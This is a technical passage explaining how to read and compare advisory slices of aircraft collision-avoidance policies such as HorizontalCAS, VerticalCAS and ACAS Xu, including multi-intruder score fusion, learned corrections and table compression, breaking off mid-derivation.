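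A larger tau should move the alert region away from the ownship. An NMAC can't happen until the aircraft lose vertical separation, so an intruder that passes before then is harmless. At a relative heading of −90° and a tau of 20 seconds, an intruder 1,000 ft away on the collision line passes in about four seconds, 16 seconds before vertical separation is lost. The dangerous positions start about 4,950 ft away (5,450 ft minus the 500 ft NMAC radius). At 60 seconds they start at around 16,000 ft, but waiting usually adds little risk with that much time left, so the alert region may shrink or vanish. A slice at long tau that still has its tau-zero alert region, like the one from the folded table in the previous section, is therefore suspicious.

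A previous advisory of weak left makes the slice lopsided, because switching to a right turn incurs the reversal penalty. Left-turn colours should therefore extend further across the boundary than they do after COC. The penalty for returning to COC too early also tends to enlarge the alert region. Neither change means that the aircraft are in more danger than in the slice with a previous advisory of COC.

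If both aircraft carry collision-avoidance equipment, coordination also affects the advisories. According to Katz and colleagues, the two should turn the same way when head-on and opposite ways in an overtake, while the best choice in a crossing is less clear. In ACAS X, one aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Turn Left". The second aircraft's logic then adds a large penalty to every left turn. An ordinary slice doesn't include this penalty, and a slice that does may have no left turns anywhere.

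### Climbs and descents: altitude against time

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, called the safe-regions study from here on, defines the tau on the axis of a VerticalCAS slice as

$$\tau = \frac{r - 500\text{ ft}}{r_v}$$

where $r$ is the horizontal distance and $r_v$ the closing speed. An intruder 10,000 ft away and closing at 475 ft/s has a tau of 20 seconds. The axis may run either way. Katz and colleagues put the imminent collision at the right-hand edge of their plots, so it is worth finding tau zero before reading anything else.

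The system has nine advisories. The table combines their definitions in the safe-regions study with the transitions the study allows.

| Advisory | Required vertical rate | Minimum acceleration | Previous advisory must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | any | none required | any |
| DNC (do not climb) | 0 or below | g/4 | any |
| DND (do not descend) | 0 or above | g/4 | any |
| DES1500 | −1,500 ft/min or below | g/4 | any |
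| CL1500 | 1,500 ft/min or above | g/4 | any |
| SDES1500 | −1,500 ft/min or below | g/3 | a climb or descent |
| SCL1500 | 1,500 ft/min or above | g/3 | a climb or descent |
| SDES2500 | −2,500 ft/min or below | g/3 | a strengthened climb or descent |
| SCL2500 | 2,500 ft/min or above | g/3 | a strengthened climb or descent |

The name "strengthen" is partly misleading. SDES1500 requires the same descent rate as DES1500 but stronger acceleration to reach it, and it can follow a climb advisory, in which case it is a reversal. Studies also differ on which advisories can follow one another. The safe-regions study includes cases where SCL2500 follows SDES2500, but Christensen and colleagues rule out that sequence. A caption should include the rule the plot uses.

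The simplest slice has both aircraft level and a previous advisory of COC, so at most five colours can appear. Where the ownship needs to act, it should descend from an intruder above it and climb away from one below. The upper and lower halves of the slice should mirror each other, because neither direction is better at equal altitude. An ownship in level flight already complies with DNC, which only stops it from starting a climb. That may be enough when the intruder is some way above. DES1500 makes the aircraft descend, so it should appear closer to the collision. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes a further penalty on jumping from COC or DNC straight to a strong advisory.

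The alert region ends at large tau because the aircraft's relative altitude can change so much before they meet. Suppose both start level at the same altitude and the controller never alerts. With the random accelerations in Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the chance that they are within 100 ft of each other vertically is about 50% after 10 seconds, 19% after 20 and 7% after 40. (This calculation ignores the limits on vertical rate.) At a tau of 40 seconds, an alert would be unnecessary more than nine times out of ten, and the controller still has time to give one later.

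Katz and colleagues point out a less obvious gap in a simplified example with three advisories. When both aircraft are level, the far end of the alert region has a notch around equal altitude where the controller gives no advisory. Although the projected miss distance is smallest there, the controller does better to wait until it is clear whether the intruder will end up above or below, because an early advisory may need to be reversed.

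Climb rate tilts the region, because an ownship climbing at $v$ is on course to meet a level intruder when the intruder's relative altitude is $h = v\tau$. At 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) and a tau of 20 seconds, that intruder is 500 ft above. In the safe-regions study's slice for a climbing ownship, the advisory is DNC or DES1500 for an intruder approaching from above and CL1500 for one slightly below. An ownship that is already climbing can get away from an intruder below by continuing to climb. VerticalCAS also penalises advisories that take the ownship through the intruder's altitude, which favours levelling off below an intruder over climbing past it.

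The reachability study includes a slice for the opposite case, with the ownship descending at 900 ft/min and a previous advisory of DES1500. Over most of the alert region, the controller strengthens the descent. When the intruder is well below, it switches to SCL1500, because descending further could cause an NMAC. The fixed inputs explain this reversal from a descent to a hard climb, which looks erratic on its own. At its current descent rate, the ownship will be 300 ft lower in 20 seconds, close to the altitude of an intruder now 300 ft below.

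Some models lack the inputs needed for certain slices. Julian and Kochenderfer left the intruder's vertical rate out of the networks they used for their safety proofs, so a slice with a climbing intruder has to come from the table or from another set of networks.

### The patch of COC next to a collision

At low tau and nearly equal altitude, an optimised vertical policy often returns to COC, which looks like a hole in the most dangerous part of the plot. Katz and colleagues explain that neither a climb nor a descent can avoid the collision there, and *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* gives the same explanation for its own slice. In the earlier inequality, $p_{\text{wait}}$ and $p_{\text{alert}}$ are then equal, so an alert adds a penalty without reducing the collision risk.

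The equations of motion give the size of the hole. A level ownship that accelerates upwards at g/4 until it reaches 25 ft/s gains

$$\Delta h = 25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.05} \approx 25t - 39 \text{ ft}$$

after $t$ seconds, once it has reached that speed at about 3.1 seconds. It needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. If the intruder also stays level, the positions with no escape form a wedge. The wedge is 200 ft tall at a tau of zero and narrows to a point at 5.6 seconds. If the controller strengthens the climb as soon as the rules allow, the point moves in to about 4.6 seconds.

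In the safe-regions study, the designers made the system use the advisory for a tau of 6 seconds whenever tau is below 6. They did this because the policy tended to give COC when an NMAC was imminent and unavoidable. By the calculation above, 6 seconds is also the shortest whole-second tau at which an ordinary climb from level flight still works, though that isn't the reason given in the study. The rule seems sensible because a manoeuvre that the model counts as futile might still work if the pilot responds more strongly than the model assumes, and an unnecessary alert does little harm by comparison.

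The rule applies the advisory for a tau of 6 seconds to every lower value, so the colours in a slice run straight across the plot between 6 and zero. Plotting code that passes the raw tau to the network skips the rule and shows a hole that the system would never act on. The rule also carries any mistake at 6 seconds down to the lower values. Even with the rule, verification found COC advisories in VerticalCAS where another advisory would have been safe.

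Whether any advisory still leaves an escape distinguishes an expected hole from a real defect. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) plots this for CL1500, separating the states where CL1500 leaves a later escape, the states where it doesn't, and the states where no advisory does. COC is expected in the last group because the reward favors it there. COC is a defect in a state where it leaves no escape but another advisory does.

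Turn slices can have a less distinct hole for the same reason. On an exact collision course at −90°, no turn at the average rates works inside about 2,900 ft, but an alert can still improve the odds because the ownship may turn faster than average and the intruder may turn away. In the Left Abeam encounter, the advisory near zero separation was strong left, so that network has no hole on that line. COC close to the ownship may also mean that the intruder is moving away, which the relative velocity will show.

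### Signs worth investigating

None of these signs proves an error, and each has at least one innocent explanation.

- Broken mirror symmetry. The fixed inputs, including the previous advisory, have to be mirrored too, so a slice at −90° should match the reflection of the slice at +90°, not its own. For climbs, both vertical rates have to change sign as well. Penalties on descending near the ground break the symmetry legitimately. Head-on slices allow an extra check, because the slices at 180° and −180° should be identical.

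- An isolated pocket of one advisory inside another. It may be the waiting notch, the hole next to a collision, a tie between scores, or a single table entry drawn as a large block. A finer grid and a margin plot will usually separate these. Formal checks have confirmed real pockets and asymmetries in an ACAS Xu network, so a pocket that survives both plots deserves a proper search.

- A turn towards the intruder. The ownship may be passing behind it, which the collision bearing will confirm. At very short range the direction may hardly matter: the Left Abeam intruder crosses at 437 ft/s and covers 500 ft in just over a second. A sign error is the other common cause. Julian and Kochenderfer define left turns as positive, but their table of turn rates for the safety proofs gives strong right as +3.5 degrees per second and strong left as −3.5, apparently a misprint.

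- Ragged borders. Nearest-neighbour lookup produces steps in a table's slice. A system with a network can have them too, since Christensen and colleagues' version moves every input to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. If a network takes continuous inputs and its border is still ragged, a poor fit is more likely, especially away from the seam directly behind the ownship.

- A smooth border in slightly the wrong place. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks gave the table's advisory 97.9% of the time for HorizontalCAS and 94.9% for VerticalCAS, so small shifts are normal. Whether a shift matters depends on how the whole encounter unfolds, which is the subject of their reachability proofs.

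- An alert region that misses the collision bearing. The likeliest cause is a wrong speed or heading in the caption. If the inputs are right, a previous turn advisory or a large tau may have moved the region.

- A missing colour. The previous advisory may rule it out, as it does for all four strengthened advisories after COC, or a coordination message may have removed one direction.

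## How to slice a policy with several intruders

A position slice has two axes, so it can vary the position of only one intruder. When there are several, the analyst fixes the heading and speed of every intruder and the position of all but one, called the free intruder, whose position varies over the whole plane. Each point shows the advisory the ownship would receive if the free intruder were there. The shapes of the advisory regions depend on how the controller weighs one intruder against another, so it helps to know that rule before looking at the slice.

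### One score per advisory from several intruders

Designers would ideally optimise a single policy against all the intruders at once, but each further intruder adds at least three variables to the state (Asmar and Kochenderfer, *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, 2013), and the table soon becomes too large to compute or store. Many systems therefore use utility fusion, in which the controller looks up the scores for each intruder as if no other were present, then combines them into one score per advisory. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) evaluated several ways of doing this and described the basic difficulty that a manoeuvre to avoid one aircraft may cause a conflict with another.

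Three rules come up repeatedly. If $Q_i(s_i,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ against intruder $i$ alone, and $\rho_i$ is that intruder's range, they are

$$Q_{\text{max-min}}(s,a) = \min_i Q_i(s_i,a)$$

$$Q_{\text{max-sum}}(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s_i,a)$$

$$Q_{\text{closest}}(s,a) = Q_k(s_k,a), \qquad k = \arg\min_i \rho_i$$

The controller issues the advisory with the highest fused score. For tables that store costs, the first two rules are called min-max and min-sum.

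An invented case with two intruders and three advisories shows how far apart the rules can be.

| | COC | Strong left | Strong right | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder A alone | −6 | −1 | −9 | strong left |
| Intruder B alone | −6 | −7 | −1 | strong right |
| Max-min | −6 | −7 | −9 | COC |
| Max-sum | −12 | −8 | −10 | strong left |
| Closest, A nearer | −6 | −1 | −9 | strong left |
| Closest, B nearer | −6 | −7 | −1 | strong right |

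The ownship should turn against either intruder alone, but max-min selects COC because each turn is bad against one intruder, while COC is only moderately bad against both. Max-sum selects the action that scores −1 against A, even though it scores −7 against B. The closest-intruder rule ignores the farther aircraft. Slices of these controllers would have different colours at the same point, although they all use the same score table.

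Max-sum counts the penalty for alerting once per intruder, although the controller alerts only once, because every pairwise score for a turn already includes that penalty. Asmar and Kochenderfer warn that this can delay alerts. In their contrived example, which uses costs instead of scores, the two rules give opposite maneuvers: a climb under min-sum and a descent under min-max.

*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) describes max-min as the more risk-averse choice, but its scores are usually still too optimistic. Each pairwise score assumes that from the next second onwards the ownship will do whatever is best against that one intruder. In the invented case, the −6 for COC against A assumes that the ownship can still turn left later, and the −6 against B assumes that it can still turn right, but it can't do both. If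 all the rewards are penalties and a second intruder never removes any of them, the true score against both aircraft can't be better than the max-min score, and it may be much worse.

The formulas also imply that if every intruder alone would produce the same advisory, all three rules return that advisory. Fusion can therefore affect a slice only at points where the pairwise advisories differ. Asmar and Kochenderfer state this result for the case of no alert, where it means that fusion never alerts earlier than the single-intruder logic would. They consider this a possible weakness, since the ownship may need to start early to pass above or below a whole group.

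### Fixed and free intruders

The plotting procedure for one intruder needs only a small change. The scores for the fixed intruders are the same at every pixel, so the code can combine them once, into one number per advisory:

$$F(a) = \min_{i\ \text{fixed}} Q_i(s_i,a) \quad \text{or} \quad F(a) = \sum_{i\ \text{fixed}} Q_i(s_i,a)$$

At each pixel it then takes the smaller of $F(a)$ and $Q_{\text{free}}(a)$ for max-min, or adds them for max-sum. A slice with five fixed intruders takes only slightly longer to compute than a slice with one.

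Two simpler plots make the fused slice much easier to understand. One is the ordinary single-intruder slice for the free intruder. The other has a single colour, which shows the advisory for the fixed intruders when the free one is absent. If every fixed intruder alone gets COC, the fused slice's alert region must lie inside the free intruder's own alert region, and any alert outside it suggests a bug. If the fixed intruders already cause an alert, the alert region may fill the whole plane, and readers can learn little about the free intruder from its size.

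With max-min, a distant free intruder normally leaves the advisory for the fixed intruders unchanged, because its scores are all close to zero and the minimum comes from the others. With max-sum, the same aircraft adds an alerting penalty to every turn. If the fixed intruders barely justify a turn, that penalty can change the advisory back to COC. The ACAS X version that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe avoids this with an "arbitration" step, which drops any intruder that would not cause an alert by itself. A slice of that system has to include the arbitration step, or it will show interference that the real logic removes.

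A closest-intruder slice is the easiest to check. A circle centred on the ownship and passing through the nearest fixed intruder divides the slice into two regions. The colours inside the circle match those of the free intruder's single-intruder slice, and the region outside is a single colour.

Which aircraft to leave free depends on the question. A slice meant to show where a newcomer would change the ownship's turn should leave the newcomer free. For a particular encounter with three intruders, it makes sense to draw three slices, each with a different intruder free. The three slices share one point, the encounter itself, and must have the same colour there.

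All the intruders share one previous advisory, because the ownship follows only one advisory at a time. In the vertical logic that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe, the penalty for starting an alert no longer applies once the ownship is responding to one intruder, so the logic may alert too early against a second. They counter this with a small bonus for COC against the second aircraft. The bonus is added in flight, so a slice made from the table alone, with a previous advisory other than COC, can show too large an alert region around the free intruder.

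At some pixels, the free intruder is so close to a fixed one that the two are in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with each other, and the question of what the ownship should do is rather artificial. A thin circle around each fixed intruder, with a radius equal to the NMAC distance, marks these pixels without removing them.

A multi-intruder slice can fix the paths of all the intruders. Asmar and Kochenderfer put two level intruders at 7,150 and 7,850 ft, both meeting the ownship head-on at 40 seconds, and varied the ownship's altitude and the time. The min-sum plot has a smaller alert region than the min-max plot, as expected from the double-counted penalties. The min-max plot resembles the single-intruder policies but alerts slightly later, especially when the ownship is between the two intruders. With arbitration, the plots for the two rules become very similar. The key also includes a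 colour, absent from single-intruder slices, for a "multithreat level-off", which limits both climbs and descents to 250 ft/min so that the ownship can pass between the intruders.

### A learned correction, and four controllers in the same encounter

*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses slices with several intruders to examine the effect of correcting the fused scores with a neural network. The aircraft fly at one altitude and detect each other within 1,000 m, and an approach within 150 m counts as an NMAC. Weak turns are 5 degrees per second and strong turns are 10. A "maintain" advisory holds the heading and counts as an alert, while COC leaves the aircraft free to fly towards its destination.

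The researchers first computed a pairwise score table by dynamic programming and fused its scores with max-min. They then added the correction:

$$Q(s,a) \approx (1-w_c)\,Q_{\text{lo}}(s,a) + w_c\,\delta(s,a)$$

Here $Q_{\text{lo}}$ is the max-min score, $\delta$ is the network's output, and $w_c$ is the correction's weight. With $w_c = 0$ the controller is plain max-min. The idea comes from Bouton and colleagues, who simply added $\delta$ to the fused score. They argued that a network should learn the error of a decent approximation more easily than the whole policy. On a simulated fishery with ten boats, their correction raised the score of a max-sum policy from 12.62 to 13.9.

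Li and colleagues trained the correction by reinforcement learning in a simulator and left the pairwise table unchanged. The intruders followed a max-min policy with some randomness. The training reward penalised closeness, NMACs, alerts, hard turns and straying from the destination. The penalties for closeness and NMACs were averaged over all the intruders in the network's input, so one dangerous aircraft among four contributes only a quarter of its penalty. That may be one reason the corrected controllers alert less, although they didn't test this.

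The study compared four controllers:

| Controller | Score from the table | Input to the correction |
|---|---|---|
| VICASMulti | max-min over the intruders | no correction |
| VICASClosest | closest intruder only | no correction |
| CorrectedSector | max-min | closest intruder in each of four sectors, and the destination |
| CorrectedClosest | max-min | four closest intruders, and the destination |

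Li and colleagues slice the policy for an encounter between the ownship and three intruders. Two intruders have fixed positions, at (600, 600) m and (600, −450) m from the ownship. The third intruder's position varies, but its heading is fixed. In a second row of slices, they move the second intruder to (450, −450) m, which reduces its distance from the ownship from 750 m to 636 m.

In the pictures, the correction generally makes the alert region more compact. In the first row, for example, VICASMulti issues a weak right turn in one situation where CorrectedClosest issues COC. In the second row, where the fixed intruder is closer, CorrectedClosest still issues strong advisories. The paper concludes that the corrected controllers are less sensitive than the baselines "but still sensitive enough to remain safe."

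The slices support the claim about sensitivity for two arrangements of intruders. To test it more widely, Li and colleagues sampled encounters with different numbers of intruders and estimated how often each controller alerts. The corrected controllers alerted less often than VICASMulti and about as often as VICASClosest, so they are less sensitive than one baseline but not the other. These estimates are better evidence than the slices because the encounters were sampled rather than chosen for a figure.

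The slices can't support the claim about safety. A strong turn in the second row shows that the controller reacts, but not that it reacts early enough or in the right direction.

### Testing that reading in simulated traffic

The same study simulated whole flights. Aircraft took off at random places in a 10 km by 10 km area and flew to random destinations for 5,000 seconds. The table gives NMACs per 1,000 flight hours at five take-off rates, in flights per square kilometre per hour. The last column gives the average route length at the highest rate, as a multiple of the direct distance.

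| Controller | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | Route length at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 16.6 | 30.2 | 57.6 | 85.5 | 1.0 |
| VICASMulti | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 92.3 | 7.7 |
| VICASClosest | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 29.0 | 1.3 |
| CorrectedSector | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CorrectedClosest | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 17.4 | 1.6 |

CorrectedClosest had the fewest NMACs per flight hour at every take-off rate, which supports the paper's interpretation for this controller. However, its lead over VICASMulti at 10 and 20 take-offs was within the statistical error. CorrectedSector had slightly more NMACs than VICASMulti at those two rates, even though it alerted less often.

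VICASMulti, the controller that alerts most readily, was no safer than having no controller in the densest traffic. At 60 take-offs its figure was 92.3, against 85.5 with no controller. The difference is only about one standard error, so calling VICASMulti worse would go slightly too far. Li and colleagues explain the result by the length of the routes. Each alert sends an aircraft on a detour, where it meets more aircraft, which cause more alerts. An aircraft that flies 7.7 times as far at the same speed stays in the air 7.7 times as long and adds to the traffic for everyone else. Counted per flight instead of per flight hour, VICASMulti had roughly eight times as many NMACs as no controller.

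A larger alert region therefore doesn't necessarily make a controller safer, nor do the simulations show that a smaller one does. How often a controller alerts matters less than whether it alerts in the right places and turns the right way. VICASClosest alerted about as often as the corrected controllers, yet at 40 take-offs it had three times as many NMACs as CorrectedClosest.

None of this is visible in the slices, because they show a single ownship with three intruders at one moment, while VICASMulti's trouble comes from thousands of detours in shared airspace. VICASMulti worked reasonably well at 5 take-offs, where more than half of all encounters involved just one intruder, but its slices would look the same there as in heavier traffic.

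A separate stress test in the same study placed a fixed number of aircraft in a ring, 2 to 4 km from the centre, and pointed them all inwards. The corrected controllers again had the fewest NMACs. VICASClosest did very badly whenever there was more than one intruder, as might be expected, since it ignores all but one aircraft. VICASMulti had the most severe NMACs. Its average severity of 0.33 corresponds to a closest approach of about 101 m, compared with about 124 m for CorrectedSector.

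### Inputs that the slices leave out

The corrected controllers have three inputs that neither axis shows: the direction to the destination, the distance to it, and that distance one step earlier. The caption omits their values, as well as the speeds, the headings in degrees and the weight $w_c$, so anyone reproducing the slices would have to guess them all.

The destination could considerably change the controller's choices. The correction network learned to avoid flying away from it, so with the destination to the left, the controller might choose a left turn it otherwise wouldn't. Li and colleagues correctly attribute the compact alert regions to the correction, but the pictures can't show how much of the effect depends on this one destination. Four panels, with the destination ahead, behind, to the left and to the right, would show this.

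The correct value for the ownship's distance to the destination one step earlier follows from its current distance, its speed, its heading relative to the destination and the length of a time step. Setting the earlier distance equal to the current one is simpler, but the network then receives inputs for an ownship that is making no progress.

Even for the uncorrected controllers, the manoeuvre that a colour represents depends on the destination. Under COC, the aircraft flies towards its destination, so it starts a turn if the destination is behind it. A "maintain" advisory at the same point would keep it flying straight, so the alert region in such a slice can be the part where the ownship does *not* turn.

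### Jumps caused by sorting the intruders

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, so designers have to decide which intruder goes into which slot. This decision can create patterns in a slice that are unrelated to how dangerous an encounter is.

CorrectedClosest sorts the intruders by distance. In the first row of slices, the fixed intruders are 750 m and 849 m from the ownship. A free intruder at 740 m takes the first slot, and the fixed intruders take the second and third. When the free intruder moves out to 760 m, it swaps places with the nearer fixed one. This move barely changes the geometry, but eight or ten of the network's inputs jump to new values. The network is not guaranteed to give the same advisory for both orders, so the advisory may change abruptly along a circle of radius 750 m, and again at 849 m. In the second row, the inner circle has a radius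 of 636 m. The advisory may also jump at 1,000 m, where the free intruder leaves the sensing range and its slot fills with zeros.

CorrectedSector avoids this particular swap but causes another problem by dividing the surroundings into four equal sectors and keeping only the closest intruder in each. Suppose the sector borders run along the two axes of the slice. When the free intruder is in the same sector as the fixed intruder at (600, 600) m, it replaces the fixed one in the correction's input if it is closer than 849 m. If it is further away, it has no effect, so the correction is constant in the outer part of that sector. Jumps can occur along the 849 m arc and along the straight sector borders. If the borders ran along the diagonals instead, the fixed intruder would be exactly on one, and a rounding error could determine which sector it belongs to.

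These jumps affect only $\delta$. The max-min score still depends on the other intruders and changes smoothly across the circles, so a small $w_c$ keeps the jumps small.

One way to check whether sorting caused an odd edge is to draw the circles and sector borders over the slice. If the edge follows one of them for some distance, sorting is the likely cause. A second test is to give the network the same intruders in a different order and compare the scores. The scores will differ somewhat because the training never included the wrong order, but a large difference for two intruders at nearly equal distance is a concern. In flight, sensor noise could swap the pair back and forth from one second to the next, and the advisory might flip with it.

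Li and colleagues had sensible reasons for both schemes. Sorting by distance roughly puts the most urgent intruder first, although they note that the closest aircraft isn't always the most dangerous. Using sectors preserves each intruder's rough position but leaves more slots empty, which may make training harder. In the simulations, CorrectedClosest had the lower NMAC rate throughout, but at 60 take-offs the difference was well within the statistical error.

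### How many slices there are

HorizontalCAS has 16,605 slices over range and bearing with one intruder. A fixed intruder can be at any of 32 ranges and 41 bearings, with any of 41 relative headings, so each one multiplies the number of cases by

$$32 \times 41 \times 41 = 53{,}792$$

With one fixed and one free intruder, there are about 893 million slices. At ten seconds each, viewing them all would take 283 years without a break. A second fixed intruder, as in the four-aircraft encounter, raises the number to about 48 trillion, or half that if swapping the two fixed intruders doesn't count as a new case.

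These figures assume that all the intruders have the same tau, for example because they are all at the ownship's altitude. If each intruder has its own tau, the factor per intruder is 81 times larger, or about 4.4 million. The ACAS Xu grid is finer. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists 39 distances, 41 values for each angle and 12 speeds, or 786,708 cases for each additional intruder at a single tau.

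For a controller that only fuses pairwise scores with max-min or max-sum, most of these slices are redundant. The fixed intruders affect the slice only through $F(a)$, which in HorizontalCAS consists of five numbers. Arrangements of intruders with the same five numbers give identical slices, and those with similar numbers give similar slices, so one slice from each group of arrangements with similar $F(a)$ is enough. Arrangements in which the scores for different fixed intruders favor opposite turns should come first, because the result there depends most on how the scores are fused.

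This shortcut doesn't work with a learned correction, because the network takes the positions as input and can respond differently to two arrangements with the same $F(a)$. A handful of slices therefore shows only a very small part of how CorrectedClosest might behave.

### Multi-intruder controllers since 2024

Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025), in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that applying ACAS X naively to several threats leads to "suboptimal and even catastrophic results". They tested six strategies for extending a pairwise ACAS Xu cost table. In each simulation, two to eight aircraft started near a circle 45 km across and headed for its centre at 800 km/h, all using the same strategy. They ran 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategy and number of aircraft.

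With two aircraft, none of the six strategies led to an NMAC. With more than three, adding up the costs did worse than choosing turns at random. According to the paper, the official ACAS Xu specification adds up costs this way. Taking the maximum cost worked much better, and a version that gives closer intruders more weight performed best with more than six aircraft. With three to five aircraft, the best strategy was a priority rule that lets only one aircraft of a pair turn. This suggests that the problem is partly a lack of coordination, which no fusion formula can fix.

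The result is less worrying for ordinary traffic, because eight aircraft converging on one point is about as hard as an encounter can get. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated three-aircraft encounters from a model of real airspace, using the vertical logic with arbitration. For one equipped aircraft and two unequipped intruders, the probability of an NMAC was 10.3% of its value without any system when the logic summed the costs, and 10.4% when it took the maximum. With TCAS, it was 13.0%. Pairwise logic can fail badly with several threats, but how often it would do so depends on how often encounters as hard as the eight-aircraft one occur.

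Roux and colleagues instead propose using reinforcement learning to train a policy for all the aircraft together. Several groups have taken up this approach, though not all with several intruders. In *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues at NASA and its contractors reported preliminary results for a drone controller from 150 conflicts, each between two drones.

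Some newer controllers handle a changing number of aircraft with attention, a network component that weights the information about each intruder and combines it all into one fixed-length list of numbers. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2024) did this in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, for aircraft that change speed and altitude in busy corridors. The combined list normally doesn't depend on the order of the intruders, so attention should remove the jumps caused by sorting, though jumps at the edge of the sensing range can remain.

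Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, used attention for 20 simulated delivery drones near Dallas, divided between two companies that trained their policies separately. When one fleet had better drones than the other, the learned policies had 0.22 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per run, while two rule-based fleets had 0.77. A learned fleet sharing the airspace with a rule-based one had 0.006.

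Roux and colleagues judge their policies by NMAC counts, and Sharifi and colleagues by NMAC counts, rewards and flight times. Neither group uses slices. Their measures are better than a slice for assessing overall safety, for the reasons the VICASMulti figures illustrate, but they don't show which encounters cause the remaining NMACs. Sharifi and colleagues suspect that these occur in very dense traffic, when one drone's manoeuvre confuses or delays the others. Slices with fixed intruders taken from the failed runs would be an easy way to investigate this.

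But the usual position plane would be a poor choice for their controller. For each intruder, the network receives the distance, speed, heading and acceleration, but not the bearing. Moving the free intruder around the ownship at a constant distance therefore leaves the network's inputs unchanged, and the slice would consist of rings. The rings would break wherever the intruder stops counting as traffic ahead, because the controller considers only drones that will reach the next junction before the ownship. A plane of distance against intruder speed would be more informative. The network also returns a probability for each of its three actions (slow down, hold speed, speed up), so plotting them would show how close a decision was, much as a margin plot does for a score table.

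## How to compare two controllers by their slices

A side-by-side comparison needs three panels. The first two show a slice for each controller, with the same fixed inputs, grid, window and colours. The third marks every point where the advisories differ. Without it, readers can easily miss a thin strip where one controller advises weak left and the other weak right.

The third panel is more useful with several colours, because some differences are more serious than others. Separate colours can mark points where only one controller alerts (one colour per controller), points where both turn the same way at different strengths, and points where they turn opposite ways.

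The fixed inputs of both slices need to describe the same physical situation, even if the two controllers use different units or coordinates. Both slices also need the same rules for forbidden advisories and in-flight penalties.

If one controller is a table with nearest-neighbour lookup and the other is a network, the table's stepped borders will leave slivers along almost every edge in the third panel. Comparing the two only at the points stored in the table is a better way to find out what the network has learned differently.

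The share of differing pixels means little by itself because it depends on the window. If a window already contains both controllers' alert regions, doubling its width and height adds only pixels where both advise COC, which cuts the share to a quarter.

It helps to browse slices before choosing which panels to include. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) describes Advisory Viewer, a tool that plots networks' advisories over any two inputs and redraws the plot as soon as the user changes another input. Stepping through tau this way is a quick way to find where a network's advisories stop resembling those in its table.

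### Four folded tables and a network

The most instructive published comparison is the 2016 ACAS Xu compression study, in which Julian and colleagues compressed the same table with a neural network and with the folding mentioned earlier, which they call origami compression and applied at four strengths.

Origami starts by splitting the score table into 25 smaller tables, one for each pair of previous advisory and new advisory. From each small table $Q_i$ it subtracts the lowest score across all values of tau:

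$$\tilde Q_i(g,\tau) = Q_i(g,\tau) - \bar Q_i(g), \qquad \bar Q_i(g) = \min_\tau Q_i(g,\tau)$$

Here $g$ stands for the range, bearing, relative heading and two speeds. Many of the remainders $\tilde Q_i$ turn out to be nearly alike. The algorithm measures how alike two of them are by

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_{ij}}{(r_i + r_j)/2}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the absolute differences between their entries, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the spreads between the highest and lowest entry in each. If $d_{ij}$ is below a chosen tolerance, one stored remainder serves for both. The algorithm also tries mirror images. All 25 offset tables $\bar Q_i$ stay in memory.

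The researchers plotted all six versions (the original, four origami tables and the network) in three situations. The first was a head-on encounter with a tau of zero and a previous advisory of COC. The second was a right-angle crossing, also with a tau of zero, after a weak right turn. The third repeated the head-on encounter with a tau of 60 seconds.

In the head-on slices at a tau of zero, the origami table with the strictest tolerance was almost identical to the original, and looser tolerances began to change the shape of the alert regions. The origami slices were also accurate for the crossing encounter. In both encounters, the network's slices had smooth regions where the original had choppy ones.

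### How the network kept the table's turns

How closely the network matched the table depended on how its errors were penalised in training. It had to learn the score of each advisory, rather than only which advisory was best, because ACAS Xu averages scores over several possible states in flight. Squared error, the usual penalty for learning numbers, ignores the order of the scores.

Suppose the table gives weak left a value of −5.0 and COC a value of −5.4, so the table's advisory is weak left. A network that outputs −5.3 and −5.1 for these advisories issues COC, while one that outputs −4.7 and −5.7 still issues weak left. Both networks have the same squared error because each is off by 0.3 on both values.

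Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error by a weight that depends on its direction:

$$L_a = w_a\,(\hat Q_a - Q_a)^2, \qquad w_a = \begin{cases} 4k & \text{if } a \text{ is the best advisory and } \hat Q_a < Q_a \\ k & \text{if } a \text{ is any other advisory and } \hat Q_a > Q_a \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q_a$ is the table's score, $\hat Q_a$ is the network's score, and $k$ is a factor greater than one. The 4 is there because each state has one best advisory and four others. In the example, the loss is now $0.45k$ for the network that wrongly issues COC and 0.18 for the one that keeps the left turn.

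The network trained with the asymmetric loss issued the same advisory as the table in 90–94% of the states where the table advised a turn, depending on the advisory. The network trained with ordinary squared error did so in 72–74%.

### A slice that matched at one tau only

At its loosest tolerance, origami left all 25 tables sharing a single remainder. The result is the heavily folded version mentioned earlier, whose head-on slice matched the original's at a tau of zero but not at 60 seconds.

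The formulas explain why. With one shared remainder, the score of advisory $a$ after previous advisory $p$ becomes

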